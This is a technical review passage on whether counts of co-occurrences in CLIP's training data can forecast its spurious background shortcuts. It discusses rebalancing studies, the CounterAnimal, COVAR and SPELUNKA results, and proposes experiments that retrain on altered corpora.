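In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used retraining to find out why CLIP copes well with drawings and other unfamiliar kinds of image. They recovered the original Flickr captions for part of ImageNet so they could train on the same photographs with either captions or labels. A CLIP model trained on the captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, and an ordinary classifier trained on 30% of the images scored 29.3%. On five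 other tests, the two differed by about 3 points or less. Captions alone evidently gave little extra robustness, and they attribute CLIP's advantage mainly to its more diverse training images.

Wen and colleagues used these captions, about 450,000 in all, and up to 3.26 million pairs from LAION to study rare classes. Besides the small number of classes in each batch, they found several other reasons why CLIP tolerates a long tail better than models trained on labels:

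- **Fuller captions.** They started with captions that contained only the class name, and then used the real titles, descriptions and tags. With more text, accuracy rose and depended less on a class's frequency.
- **More data.** Larger samples from LAION had the same two effects.
- **Other concepts.** CLIP can learn from pictures of things outside the test's classes, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't use.
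- **Varied pictures.** Models depended less on frequency when the images within a class were more diverse.

Imbalance in the training data still does harm. When Wen and colleagues trained models on LAION images with the milder class imbalance of the Flickr captions, the models became less biased towards common classes. They also cut some classes to one captioned image or none, and left the rest unchanged. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this data failed on the reduced classes. This is direct evidence that the number of examples affects accuracy, which the correlation across concepts could not show.

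The model did much better on the same classes when it used a text encoder from an existing CLIP model. That encoder had already learned the words from far more data. So a model does poorly on a rare class partly because it hasn't learned the name, as with the cash machines.

### Showing rare concepts more often

Newer methods leave the collection of pairs as it is and change how often the model trains on each one. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* groups similar images into 50,000 clusters and draws from each in proportion to

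$$c^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is the size of the cluster. With $\alpha=1$ the clusters keep their natural proportions, and with $\alpha=0$ they all contribute equally. With $\alpha=0.2$, a cluster of a million images contributes only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand. Short training runs gave these accuracies, in percent:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Let It Wag! (rare concepts) |
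|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 5.1 |

In a longer run, with a new selection of images in every pass, changing the proportions without changing the amount of training raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 46.5% on the rare concepts. This shows that accuracy on rare concepts is low partly because a model trains on them so seldom. Some of the extra examples were repeats of the same pictures, so the result doesn't show what the same number of new pictures would do.

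Ghosh and colleagues balance named concepts instead of clusters, using the tags in DataConcept. They draw 20,480 pairs at random and pick 4,096 of them, one at a time, for the batch. An image scores higher if its concepts are still scarce in the batch, with a bonus for concepts that are rare among the 20,480. If the limit is 40 images per concept and the batch already has 30 images of dogs and none of sumo wrestlers, "dog" adds $(40-30)/40=0.25$ to an image's score and "sumo" adds 1, before the bonus. Once a concept exceeds its limit, no more images containing it can enter the batch.

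This improved ImageNet accuracy by up to 7%, and accuracy on "Let It Wag!" also rose. A second version, which prioritizes images with many concepts, improved retrieval by up to 9.1%.

Both papers focus on accuracy and don't measure whether rebalancing weakens shortcuts. In theory, rebalancing need not weaken them. Suppose a model trains on every camel picture ten times as often. If 80% of those pictures show a desert, that share stays the same, and a desert is still evidence for "camel" over "cow" by 160 to 1. The model may learn to recognise the animals better, which would make the desert matter less, but the association between camels and deserts doesn't change.

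Ghosh and colleagues' limit could have a larger effect because it also applies to backgrounds. When "sand" is over its limit, an image of a camel on a dune can no longer enter the batch, but one of a camel in a zoo can, so the share of camel images set in deserts should fall. Their tags would make it easy to measure how far the share falls, and testing CLIP on images of cows in deserts would show whether the drop changes its answers.

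### What 194 released models can add

Retraining at full scale is expensive, so it is tempting to compare existing models instead. In their July 2026 audit, Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and misleading cue that a model handles worst. Besides the cars, they tested hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The misleading cue there is gender, and the hardest group is typically blond men. These are the rank correlations across the models:

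| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On UrbanCars, models trained on more data tend to do better, but larger models don't. Among models that differ only in size, the larger one was 4.2 points worse on average, though individual results went both ways. For pictures where both the background and the extra object point to the wrong answer, accuracy correlates with the amount of training data at 0.54 and with model size at 0.16.

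Sarridis and colleagues also argue that careful data selection matters a lot. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a heavily curated dataset, average 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on a set they call CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

The dataset averages don't establish that the data caused the differences in score. DFNDR-2B's averages are almost the same as those of the MobileCLIP2 model family, so its good score could come from the models' design or training method. The Perception Encoder family's averages are identical to those of its dataset, so comparing averages can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the data. CommonCrawl-2.5B may also be curated, because it appears to be the larger version of MetaCLIP's data, which limits the number of pairs per query.

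A better comparison is between CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from the same source. CLIP scores 62.0% on UrbanCars when trained on either dataset, but on CelebA it scores 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data. Filtering may therefore help with some shortcuts but not others.

Averaging over different model designs can also reverse a result. On UrbanCars, MetaCLIP-400M, which balances concepts, scores higher than LAION-400M with ViT-B/16 (71.2% against 66.4%) and slightly higher with ViT-B/32 (54.4% against 52.0%). Its average across designs is lower (47.5% against 60.3%), which seems to count against balancing, but that low average must come from other designs.

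Models trained on the same data can get very different scores. The largest SigLIP 2 model gets 50.4% on UrbanCars with images 256 pixels wide and 73.6% with images 384 pixels wide. According to Tschannen and colleagues, such versions share the first 95% of their training. No count of the training data could predict the 23-point difference between them. The 194 models also share just 24 datasets, so they provide much less independent evidence about data than 194 models trained on different datasets would.

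### From gender to deserts

The causal evidence is strongest for gender, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues altered the co-occurrence itself and trained on as many as 10 billion examples. The LAION subsets in the camera experiment were only about one-sixtieth the size of LAION-400M, so that shortcut might disappear with more data, but the results for gender give little reason to expect this. More data from the same web contains the same correlations, and *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found no reduction in the association between gender and occupation when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples.

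None of these studies changed how often a named object appears with a visible background, which a forecast about camels or seals would depend on. A fairly simple experiment could do this. In the invented corpus, 80,000 of the 100,000 "camel" images show a desert. Removing 75,000 of those desert images leaves 25,000 camel images, of which 20% show a desert, and a desert then favours "camel" over "cow" by 40 to 1 instead of 160 to 1. One model would train on this reduced data and a second on data with 75,000 camel images removed at random, so that both have the same number of camel images. If the first model makes fewer mistakes with cows in deserts, the co-occurrence of camels and deserts caused some of the second model's mistakes. The computing required isn't prohibitive, since the cluster-sampling study trained its models, some of them on LAION-400M, with eight graphics processors.

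## Whether counts forecast the shortcuts found in trained models

Retraining can show that a co-occurrence causes errors, but someone first has to decide which co-occurrence to alter. A forecast would make that choice from counts of the training data alone, before anyone examines the model. The theory suggests a score for ranking the predictions. For a cue and two class names, $a$ and $b$, it is

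$$\ln\frac{p(\text{cue in image}\mid a\text{ in caption})}{p(\text{cue in image}\mid b\text{ in caption})}$$

For a desert with the names "camel" and "cow", this is the logarithm of the 160-to-1 ratio in the invented corpus.

A thousand classes and a thousand cues make about 500 million such combinations. Most are useless because, for example, no background is likely to make CLIP mistake a cow for a teapot. The ranking should therefore favour classes that look alike. Using the CLIP model under test to identify them would break the rule, but an image model trained on other data could be used instead.

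### Testing and scoring the predictions

Each prediction needs the same kind of test as the one with boats and the empty lake, this time using pictures of an empty desert and an empty meadow. Testing with pictures of cows in both places would then show how often the desert changes the model's answer.

Two useful scores are precision, the share of top-ranked predictions that the tests confirm, and rank correlation, which measures how closely the count-based ranking of cues matches their ranking by influence on the model.

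Precision means little without a baseline, because some randomly chosen cues would also pass the tests. A language model that predicts shortcuts from the class names is a tougher baseline, and would surely propose deserts as a shortcut for camels. Its predictions also partly reflect co-occurrence, because it learned from much of the same web text. If the tests confirmed 30 of 100 predictions from counts and 20 of 100 from the language model, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point lead could be due to chance. With 400 predictions from each method and the same confirmation rates, the standard error would be about 3 points.

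A forecast could also beat the language model for the wrong reason. Photographs of flying flamingos may be rare in the training data, but the birds in them are also small, distant and oddly shaped. Any model might do badly on them, whatever its training data contained.

The decisive test compares two models of the same design trained on corpora that differ in how often the cue and the name occur together. For example, removing 75,000 of the desert images of camels from the invented corpus should weaken the desert's pull towards "camel" in an ideal CLIP model by ln 4, or about 1.4, measured in similarity divided by temperature. The researchers would test both models on the same pictures, so a picture that is hard for every model can't produce this difference. They would also need several training runs on each corpus, since two runs on the same data can give different models.

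### Pacifiers and babies

An early finding about CLIP makes a good example. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, used an object detector to find what else was in ImageNet's photographs. They then compared the accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models on pictures with and without each of these things:

| Other thing in the picture | Class | Accuracy with the thing minus accuracy without it | Class it is confused with |
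|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | Baby pacifier | 62.1 | Water bottle |
| Can | Can opener | 45.2 | Letter opener |
| Hand | Eraser | 18.5 | Pencil case |
| Ring | Whistle | 15.2 | Padlock |
| Pencil | Pencil sharpener | 8.4 | Pencil case |

(For pacifiers, the text of the paper gives a difference of about 69 points.)

Yang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to babies and pacifiers often appearing together in ImageNet. But OpenAI trained CLIP on its own web data, and Yang and colleagues did not count how often the two appear together there. They also compared only photos of pacifiers with and without babies, and did not test whether CLIP treats photos of babies differently when a pacifier is present. A pacifier photographed alone may be harder to recognise for another reason, such as still being in its packaging.

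The class names may also contribute to the shortcuts. "Baby pacifier", "can opener" and "pencil sharpener" all contain the name of the cue. A picture of a baby partly matches the words "baby pacifier" even if babies and pacifiers never appeared together in training.

A forecast for this pair would go as follows:

1. Choose a model with public training data, such as a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M.
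2. Find the captions that mention a pacifier. The search should include synonyms such as "soother" and the British "dummy", but exclude shop dummies and crash-test dummies. Do the same for "water bottle" and other possible wrong answers.
3. Use a detector to find what share of the images for each name show a baby, and check a sample by hand.
4. Calculate the score for "pacifier" against each of the other names. Do this for every other class and cue as well, and record where the pacifier and the baby come in the ranking.
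5. Show the model pictures of babies without pacifiers, and the same scenes without the babies. Use the prompt "a photo of a pacifier", which doesn't mention a baby, and include "a photo of a baby" among the options.
6. Repeat the test with a model trained on a corpus in which fewer of the "pacifier" images show babies.

The outcome of the third step is uncertain. Many captions that mention pacifiers probably come from shops, which often photograph the product alone on a white background. If so, babies might appear in fewer of these images than one would expect, and the pair of pacifier and baby might rank low.

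Even a high rank would be weak evidence that counting is worthwhile, since almost anyone would guess that pacifiers are associated with babies. The whistle and the ring are a better test because the link is less obvious.

### CounterAnimal's backgrounds and the LAION tallies

CounterAnimal has 45 animals on which to test a forecast, but Wang and colleagues chose its backgrounds using a model's accuracy. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on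 grass.

Comparing only the best and worst backgrounds exaggerates the differences. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% on each of four backgrounds, with 130 photographs of each. Its measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds would still typically differ by about 9 points, well above the 5-point threshold.

Wang and colleagues also built a second version, CounterAnimal-I, in which an ordinary ImageNet classifier (ResNet-50) selected the backgrounds. These are the average drops in accuracy from easy to hard, in points:

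| Model | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with the ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (made the first selection) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (made the second selection) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each of the two models used to select photographs has a drop 10 to 12 points larger on the set it helped to make than on the other. The other two CLIP models do about equally badly on both sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures shortcuts specific to CLIP, but this table suggests that a good part of the drop is common to CLIP and ImageNet models. The hard photographs may be harder for any model, or web images and ImageNet may share many correlations.

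To check whether the hard backgrounds are rare in training data, Wang and colleagues used an online search tool to find the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched each animal's name, then tallied their backgrounds. The tallies usually predict which background is harder. Of the 42 animals whose tallies cover the same two backgrounds as the benchmark, the easy background is more common for 34 and the hard one for 7, with one tie.

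But the counts don't predict the size of the drop. Across the 42 animals, the rank correlation between the ratio of the two counts (after adding 1 to each) and the drop for the LAION-400M ViT-B/32 is about zero. African hunting dogs appear on grass in 78 images and with trees in 3, and accuracy drops by 21 points. Water snakes appear in water in 34 images and on the ground in 29, yet accuracy drops by 68 points, from 69% to 1%.

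The tallies are small, and the selection removed every animal with a small drop, which makes a correlation harder to find. The tallies also leave out the competing names. In theory, the drop depends on how much more often the ground appears with other snakes' names than with "water snake". If most other snakes are usually photographed on the ground, then a ground background makes CLIP less likely to choose "water snake", even though many water snakes appear there. The word "water" in the name may also increase the drop.

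The evidence from the 34 correct directions may also be partly circular. Search tools of this kind usually rank images with a CLIP model. If that model scores polar bears higher when they are on snow, its top 100 will contain a larger share of snowy pictures than the corpus's polar bear images do. Tallying a random sample of all the images whose captions name the animal would avoid this bias.

Wang and colleagues' results for single animals nearly allow a decisive test of whether counts forecast shortcuts. They tested three ViT-B/32 models, trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and OpenAI's data. In that order, the models' accuracy on black storks is 63, 18 and 9 points lower against sky than against grass. Their accuracy on pelicans is 14, 31 and 52 points lower against sky than against water. The researchers chose the backgrounds using the LAION-400M model, which may have inflated its 63-point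 drop, but this can't explain why the pelican drops are so much larger for the other two models. The difficulty of the photographs alone can't explain it either, because all three models were tested on the same ones. Someone could count how often these birds and their look-alikes appear with each background in both LAION corpora, and check whether the counts differ in the same direction as the drops.

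### How many of the errors come from the background?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that the background causes few of the errors on CounterAnimal. Its method groups similar patches of an image and hides one group at a time from the encoder. It treats the regions whose removal most lowers the image's similarity to the predicted label as the reason for the prediction, and classifies an error as background-driven if these regions lie mostly outside the animal.

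The CLIP model that Agarwal and colleagues analysed mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each group. They therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. About 60% of the errors were confusions between classes that GPT-4o judged to look alike. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint and scale, such as flamingos in different poses in the two groups.

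Their method probably underestimates the background's effect, though. Suppose CLIP labels a jaguar in tall grass "cheetah". Most of the similarity to "cheetah" comes from the spotted cat, so the method attributes the error to the animal. But the cat is nearly as similar to "jaguar", so the grass may have caused the error. According to the theory, a background should matter most in this situation. It would be better to measure how much each region changes the difference between the two similarity scores.

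They also made a test, COVAR, that gives more control over the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image editor place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. Accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited photographs than on the originals. It hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. The editor may have damaged some objects, but every object appears in all 20 settings, including harmless ones. The 660 combinations of class and setting would be much better for testing a forecast than CounterAnimal, which keeps only the pairs with large drops.

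### Starting from the model instead

Other methods search a trained model for associations that nobody thought to look for. They can't forecast anything, because they need the finished model, but they can produce a list of shortcuts to compare with a forecast. The framework that Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, introduce works like this:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a set, such as 2,000 photographs of faces.
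2. A language model extracts short phrases from the descriptions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and software merges phrases with the same meaning.
3. The model under test ranks the images by their similarity to a query, such as "person".
4. For each phrase, the score is its share among the top-ranked images minus its share in the whole set.

For example, when AIMv2 (another model that matches images with text) ranked images for the query "person", Asian women's share of the top images was 18.7 percentage points above their share of the full set.

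The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these needn't reverse the result. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that it mentions a smile that is there, and $\beta$ the chance that it mentions one that isn't. The expected score is then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the observed score has the same sign as the true one. For example, if 50% of the top images and 30% of the whole set show smiles, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, captions will mention smiles for 45% of the top images and 31% of the whole set, so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14.

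The proof assumes that the top images have the same error rates as the rest. Suppose 30% of the images in each group show a smile, but the top images are clearer, so $\alpha$ is 0.9 there and 0.7 elsewhere. With $\beta=0.1$, the captions will mention smiles for 34% of the top images and 28% of the others. This is a false difference of 6 points, and Parent and colleagues generally report differences above 5.

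Their guarantee for finite samples is also weak. With 100 top images out of 2,000, it ensures the right sign with 95% probability only if the difference is more than about 15 points after shrinking. In practice, they resample the images to see which differences are stable.

SPELUNKA's headline result is an average AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for a classifier that predicts which images the model ranks in its top 5% for a query. The classifier's inputs are the same model's similarities between each image and 16 of the discovered phrases. The AUROC therefore measures how well some of the model's scores predict another of its scores, and doesn't measure any effect of the training data. SPELUNKA did better than four other discovery methods, but a comparison with 16 random phrases would show how much the choice of phrases matters.

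They also tested the associations on a second set of faces, and 14 of the 15 found with the first set kept the same sign. In the exception, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B ranked smiling people lower in the first set and slightly higher in the second. This is also the only one of the 15 associations from a model trained on LAION, where outsiders could compare the association with concept counts in the training data.

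One of their smaller experiments would be a good test of whether counts forecast shortcuts. They turned a random half of a set of television pictures grey and searched the set for "expensive" with one of OpenAI's CLIP models. None of the top 20 results were grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Because they chose the grey pictures at random, removing the colour must have lowered those pictures' scores. Software can easily detect grey images, so one could count how many in LAION have captions containing "expensive", then repeat the search with a model trained on LAION.

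### Which failures could counts have revealed?

Dreyer and colleagues also used their breakdown of CLIP's internal signals to look for failures. They took images that didn't belong to a class but scored highly for it anyway. If one of the signals contributed far more than it normally does for that class (over three standard deviations above its average), they inspected it by hand. Their total of over 220 failures falls into four kinds, each of which would need a different count:

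| Kind of failure | Cases | What one would have to count | Gain from a fuller class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | Captions that use each meaning | 0.135 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | Captions with the whole phrase and with each part | 0.060 |
| Lettering in the image | 21 | Images that show words from their captions | 0.068 |
| Misleading visual cues | 57 | Caption words together with visible things | −0.001 |

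The last column shows how much better, in AUROC, CLIP models separated real members of the class from the misleading images when the prompt used ImageNet's full class name, which often includes synonyms.

Captions alone could have revealed many of the failures in the first two rows. If most captions with "crane" are about construction machines, CLIP will probably match the word to machines as well as birds. But a construction machine of this kind is also called a crane, so the error comes from an ambiguous prompt and not a shortcut. A fuller name helps because it specifies which meaning is intended.

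If captions often repeat words visible in the image, CLIP can learn to read, and almost any class name written on a sign could then mislead it. The counts might predict this general weakness, but ranking individual pairs of concepts would be of little use.

Only the 57 misleading cues are clearly shortcuts. Some of them may come from an earlier study's list of 50, which Dreyer and colleagues also used in their tests. Fuller class names don't help with these cues at all. If the model connects a class with something in the background, a clearer class name doesn't break that connection.

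These 57 cases could test a forecast's recall, the share of known shortcuts it catches. The test would rank all pairs of class names and cues by their counts in the model's training data, then check how many of the 57 come near the top. It wouldn't measure precision, because a pair that isn't among the 57 may be harmless or may not have come up in ImageNet's photographs.

### Which requirements the studies meet

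The table covers the main studies of cues and associations and omits studies that count only single concepts. A "yes" in the first column means the ranking uses only training data, though the researchers may have settled on that ranking after testing the model.

| Study | Ranks predictions from the model's own training data | Tests the cue without the object | Alters the training data and retrains |
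|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and Xie | Yes | No | No |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stojnić and colleagues | No | Partly, by comparing images with images | Yes |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Dreyer and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Parent and colleagues | No | Partly | No |

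None of these studies compares predictions from counts with a language model's guesses. Girrbach and colleagues could add this comparison most easily because they already have counts and measured gender associations for 2,261 words. They would only need to ask a language model how strongly CLIP associates each word with women or men. If its guesses predicted the measured associations as well as the counts did, labelling 200 million people would have improved the forecast little.

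Qu and Xie's table of 236 million word pairs could supply a first ranking for objects and scenes, although it records what captions mention, not what images show. The tests would need pictures of each cue without the object, which an image generator could make and people could check.
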